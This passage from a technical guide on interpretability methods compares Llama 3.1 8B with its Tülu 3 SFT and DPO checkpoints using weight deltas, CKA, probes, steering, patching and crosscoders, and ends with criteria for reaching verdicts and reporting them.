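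Hybrid models can also behave unlike either parent. When Laubrock put one SFT layer beneath the base layers of Apertus, the sensitivity was 0.73, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that in Gemma 3 1B, replacing fine-tuned activations with base ones was disruptive along any direction, because the two models had become very different.

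The tests are still worth running, but they need controls. In the same Gemma experiment, the direction under study still had a much larger effect on the fine-tuning data than the control directions did. Laubrock repeated the stitching on a judgment that had barely changed during post-training, and the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. He notes that this control was far from chance, and that small disturbances matter less there, so it doesn't fully explain the odd hybrids.

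The opposing position is that causal tests are too narrow to replace broad similarity measures. Each test needs a behaviour, a pair of inputs and a score, so it can't find a change that nobody thought to test. Patching $x_1$ in the rewired network shows that the old behaviour is gone but not that the network now responds to $x_2$. Broad measures don't require guessing what changed, and they can be more consistent. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiments, subspace overlap separated SFT from DPO in all four settings, while causal gain, which measures how strongly the behaviour responds to a push along the subspace, varied with the condition and the estimation method.

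Consistency is weak evidence that a metric measures the right thing. In the toy network, CKA was 1 in all three cases, although the behaviour survived in only one. Causal gain may vary because models really do differ in how they use a representation. For repetition in Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, the separation between examples with and without the behaviour was almost the same in the base and instruction-tuned models (7.55 and 7.16), but the causal gain rose from 0.21 to 0.60.

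Broad measures also depend on the choice of text, token and layer, and they don't always agree. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. The share of mutual nearest neighbours didn't separate the two designs, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the three and from 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5. These models were trained independently, so the figures show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do between training stages.

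I think much of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that a particular behaviour still works the same way with the claim that nothing else changed. Supporting the first claim requires an intervention, and no similarity score can substitute for it. No number of interventions can prove the second. A broad measure can't prove it either, though it can refute the claim.

A common compromise is to use a broad measure to decide where to intervene. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* uses CKA to pick a layer, then copies the fine-tuned model's activations into the original at that layer. This raised the similarity of their outputs from 0.72 to 0.79, while patching the third layer had almost no effect. But if the change that matters lies in a low-variance direction, or in a layer that barely moved, a researcher relying on CKA will patch the wrong place. Patching every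 layer, including those where CKA is close to 1, avoids this but takes more computation.

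## Running a full comparison on three checkpoints

It makes sense to run the tests that need the least compute first, because their results can show where the more demanding ones are worth running. Llama 3.1 8B and its Tülu 3 descendants make a good example because their developers published a checkpoint after every stage, and several groups have measured them. This example uses three checkpoints named in *Tulu 3* (2024): Llama-3.1-8B, the base model; Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which follows supervised fine-tuning; and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, which follows preference training. It omits a fourth checkpoint, after reinforcement learning, to keep the comparison small.

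Three checkpoints allow three comparisons: base with SFT, SFT with DPO, and base with DPO. The third adds information because DPO could partly undo what SFT did. Suppose the SFT weight delta has norm 10 and the DPO delta has norm 2. The total delta then has norm 8 if DPO only reversed part of the SFT change, 12 if it continued in the same direction, and about 10.2 if the two deltas are unrelated.

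### From the cheapest test to the most expensive

| Step | What it needs | Rough cost for this family |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | The checkpoint files | 16 GB per file, no graphics card |
| 2. Activations | Unlabelled prompts, one forward pass each | 10,000 prompts; 2.6 GB per model to store one token position at 32 layers |
| 3. Frozen and fresh probes | Labels for a few hundred texts | Minutes, using saved activations |
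| 4. Steering transfer | Two contrasting sets of texts, and generated answers | 9,000 answers for nine donor–recipient pairs, 200 prompts and five strengths |
| 5. Patching | Matched pairs of inputs and a score | Four forward passes per prompt for a layer swap; about 84,000 per model for a full map |
| 6. Dictionaries | Training runs | Hours to days on one graphics card |

Step 2 uses 10,000 prompts because measuring the effective rank of the activations takes about that many samples, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Even with 10,000 prompts, ordinary CKA has a chance level of up to 0.29 in 4,096 dimensions, so debiased CKA is the better choice. If the prompts include the labelled texts, those texts don't need to be run again for steps 3 and 4.

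Step 2 can also show that a probe test would be pointless. A probe test would have been pointless for the checkpoints Tsatsos set aside, because their activations differed from the base models' by only 0.6 to 1.8%.

CKA can miss changes in how tokens group together. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts each model's activations into clusters and compares the clusterings. It scores every pair of tokens in each model by how similar their cluster memberships are. If a pair scores 0.9 in one model and 0.4 in the other, the difference is 0.5. The alignment score is one minus the average difference over all pairs.

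In one comparison of the Tülu 3 checkpoints, the largest change was between the base model and SFT. DPO left the early layers largely unchanged. The score comes from clustering each model's activations, but the clustering typically assigned only about 45% of tokens to any cluster. The formula treats two tokens with no cluster as fully alike, so the score depends partly on which tokens the clustering leaves out. Clustering one model's activations twice with different seeds would give a floor, since it would show how much change the method measures when the model is the same.

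For patching, Zhou's layer swap is a good start because it needs so few runs. A full map of every token and layer would take about 84,000 runs for the city statements that Du and colleagues patched (11 tokens × 32 layers × 238 pairs). Zhou's checks are worth copying. Putting a model's own activations back into it should reproduce its output exactly, and all four hybrids should share one final output step. The swap also needs repeating at several layers, since the average interaction between early and late layers across Zhou's five model families was 1.80 logits with a join halfway up the model and 0.34 with a join at the last layer.

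The behaviours to patch should include one that the stage was not expected to change, such as judging simple facts, and one that it targeted, such as refusal. The habits that *Chunky Post-Training* tracked across the Tülu 3 stages are also good candidates, since their strength changed without a clear pattern.

Dictionaries come last because they need training and their latents vary with the random seed. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a crosscoder for two checkpoints took about 6 hours to train on one 80 GB graphics card, and one for three checkpoints took about 12. A crosscoder trained on all three Tülu checkpoints would give each latent one direction per stage.

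A crosscoder can pass a quality check and still produce an unreliable list of new latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) accepts a crosscoder if it explains more than 75% of the variance with at most 250 active latents in both models. The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B would pass, with 76.6% of the variance explained and 201 active latents, but half of its "chat-only" latents were false.

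### Published results for this family

"Unmeasured" means that none of the studies named here gives a value.

| Measure | Base → SFT | SFT → DPO | Base → DPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 6.8% | 81.4% | Unmeasured | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Numerical rank of the weight delta | Unmeasured | 99.8% of maximum | Unmeasured | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Effective rank of last-layer activations | Rises | Rises | Rises | *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* |
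| Cluster alignment | Largest change | Early layers largely unchanged | Less alike than neighbouring stages | Specht and colleagues |
| CKA | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | – |
| Truth probe, frozen minus fresh accuracy | −0.4 to +2.2 points | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Du and colleagues |
| Truth vector, normalized gain | 1.01 to 1.03 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Du and colleagues |
| Refusal vector, normalized gain | 0.85 added, 0.00 ablated | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Du and colleagues |
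| Correlation of knowledge maps | 0.979 to 0.998 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Du and colleagues |
| Interaction of early and late layers | +0.46 logits | Unmeasured | +1.73 logits | Zhou |
| Crosscoder latents exclusive to one model | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | – |

Mukherjee and colleagues report 6.8% twice for the same model name, once for SFT and once for DPO on unfamiliar data, so one row may be mislabelled. Recounting from the files would settle it. The 81.4% reflects one training run more than DPO in general. When the same researchers ran DPO themselves from the same SFT checkpoint, only 63.3% of the weights stayed the same.

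The effective rank comes from a related release, Tülu 3.1. Effective rank describes each model separately, so two models could have the same value but use entirely different directions.

On five of the six truth datasets, the frozen probe was slightly more accurate than the fresh one. Both probes were simple differences of means fitted on other kinds of statement, so neither was the best possible classifier for the test set, and the frozen probe's higher accuracy doesn't mean that SFT improved the old direction.

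Zhou's interaction of 1.73 logits is the only causal result for the DPO checkpoint. It is well above what ordinary further training produces. Continuing to pretrain the same base on code or biomedical text gave −0.002 and +0.018, although those were small training runs. The 1.27-logit difference between the DPO interaction and the SFT interaction of 0.46 can't be credited to DPO, because Zhou scores each model at the first token where it disagrees with the base, and the SFT and DPO models can disagree with it at different places and over different words. Running the swap directly between SFT and DPO would provide the missing causal result for that step.

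Other model families suggest what the empty cells might hold:

- For probes, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that in OLMo 2 7B accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The probe directions in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also barely moved after SFT.
- For CKA, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with several methods. In the last third of the layers, the DPO model's similarity to a model trained with another method fell to about 0.62. That is a distance between two later models, so it doesn't show how far either moved from its starting point.
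- For dictionaries, the nearest result is the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's chat model, with its 97 exclusive latents.

The probe results make it likely that DPO mostly preserved readable information in the Tülu models too. They provide little evidence about whether DPO changed how the model uses that information, which is where Zhou's result suggests a change.

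### From results to a verdict

Each verdict applies to one behaviour and one pair of checkpoints, and it needs cut-offs for what counts as working and failing. For example, a frozen probe might count as working if its AUC is within 0.02 of the fresh probe's and as failing if it is more than 0.05 below. A steering vector might count as working at a normalized gain of 0.8 or more and as failing at 0.2 or less. These values are a matter of judgement, but they should be guided by the floor and ceiling used to calculate each measure's calibrated score.

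| Verdict | Pattern of results | Test that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Frozen and fresh probes match. The earlier model's vector steers the later model as well as its own does. Patching works in both directions. | Patch again on text from the stage's own training data, in the chat template. |
| Same information, moved direction | The fresh probe works and the frozen one fails. Only the later model's own vector steers it. | Try the fresh probe on texts where the property and its usual wording come apart, such as negated statements. If it fails there, it was reading the wording. |
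| Same direction, changed use | Frozen and fresh probes match, but the old vector or patch has lost its effect. | Steer at several times the original strength. If the old effect returns, only a threshold has moved. |
| Information lost | Both probes fail at every layer, and neither model's vector works. | Retrain briefly on the old task, next to a control that never learned it. If the model relearns much faster, part of the mechanism survived. |
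| Undecided | The frozen probe drops a lot and the fresh probe drops less, or results fall between the cut-offs. | Fit the fresh probe on several times as many labelled texts. If it recovers fully, the direction moved. If it levels off lower, some information is probably gone. |

Two checkpoints should be called a match only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within the chosen margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Its recall of information from the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe showed no significant trend. The model seems to have kept the information but used it differently, though they warn that the probe result doesn't prove the information stayed constant.

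In the published results, truthfulness comes close to "unchanged" between the base and SFT checkpoints, except that Du and colleagues found that activations from the SFT model often fail in the base model.

It is unclear whether the model's representation of refusal changed over the same stage, because the base model's refusal vector worked when added but not when ablated. Ablation was a weak test here, since even ablating the SFT model's own vector left most refusals in place. The easiest next step is to run a frozen probe and a fresh probe for harmful requests.

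Between SFT and DPO, every behaviour is undecided, because counts of unchanged weights can't settle any of them.

### What the write-up should contain

A reader should be able to check the verdict as well as repeat the measurements. The write-up should give:

1. The three checkpoints by full name and revision, since Tülu 3, Tülu 3.1 and Meta's Instruct model are easy to confuse.
2. The number format of the stored files, the format in which the models ran, and the rule for counting a weight as unchanged.
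3. The prompts, responses, token positions and layers, in the detail already listed for activation measurements, plus the layer at which any hybrid model was joined.
4. The floor and ceiling for each measure, and how much they varied between runs.
5. The cut-offs and the rule for choosing layers, in a dated file that predates the results.
6. Every result that disagreed with the verdict, in the same table as the results that support it. For refusal in the SFT model, reporting only the addition test would have suggested that the old direction still worked, and reporting only the ablation test would have suggested that it did not.
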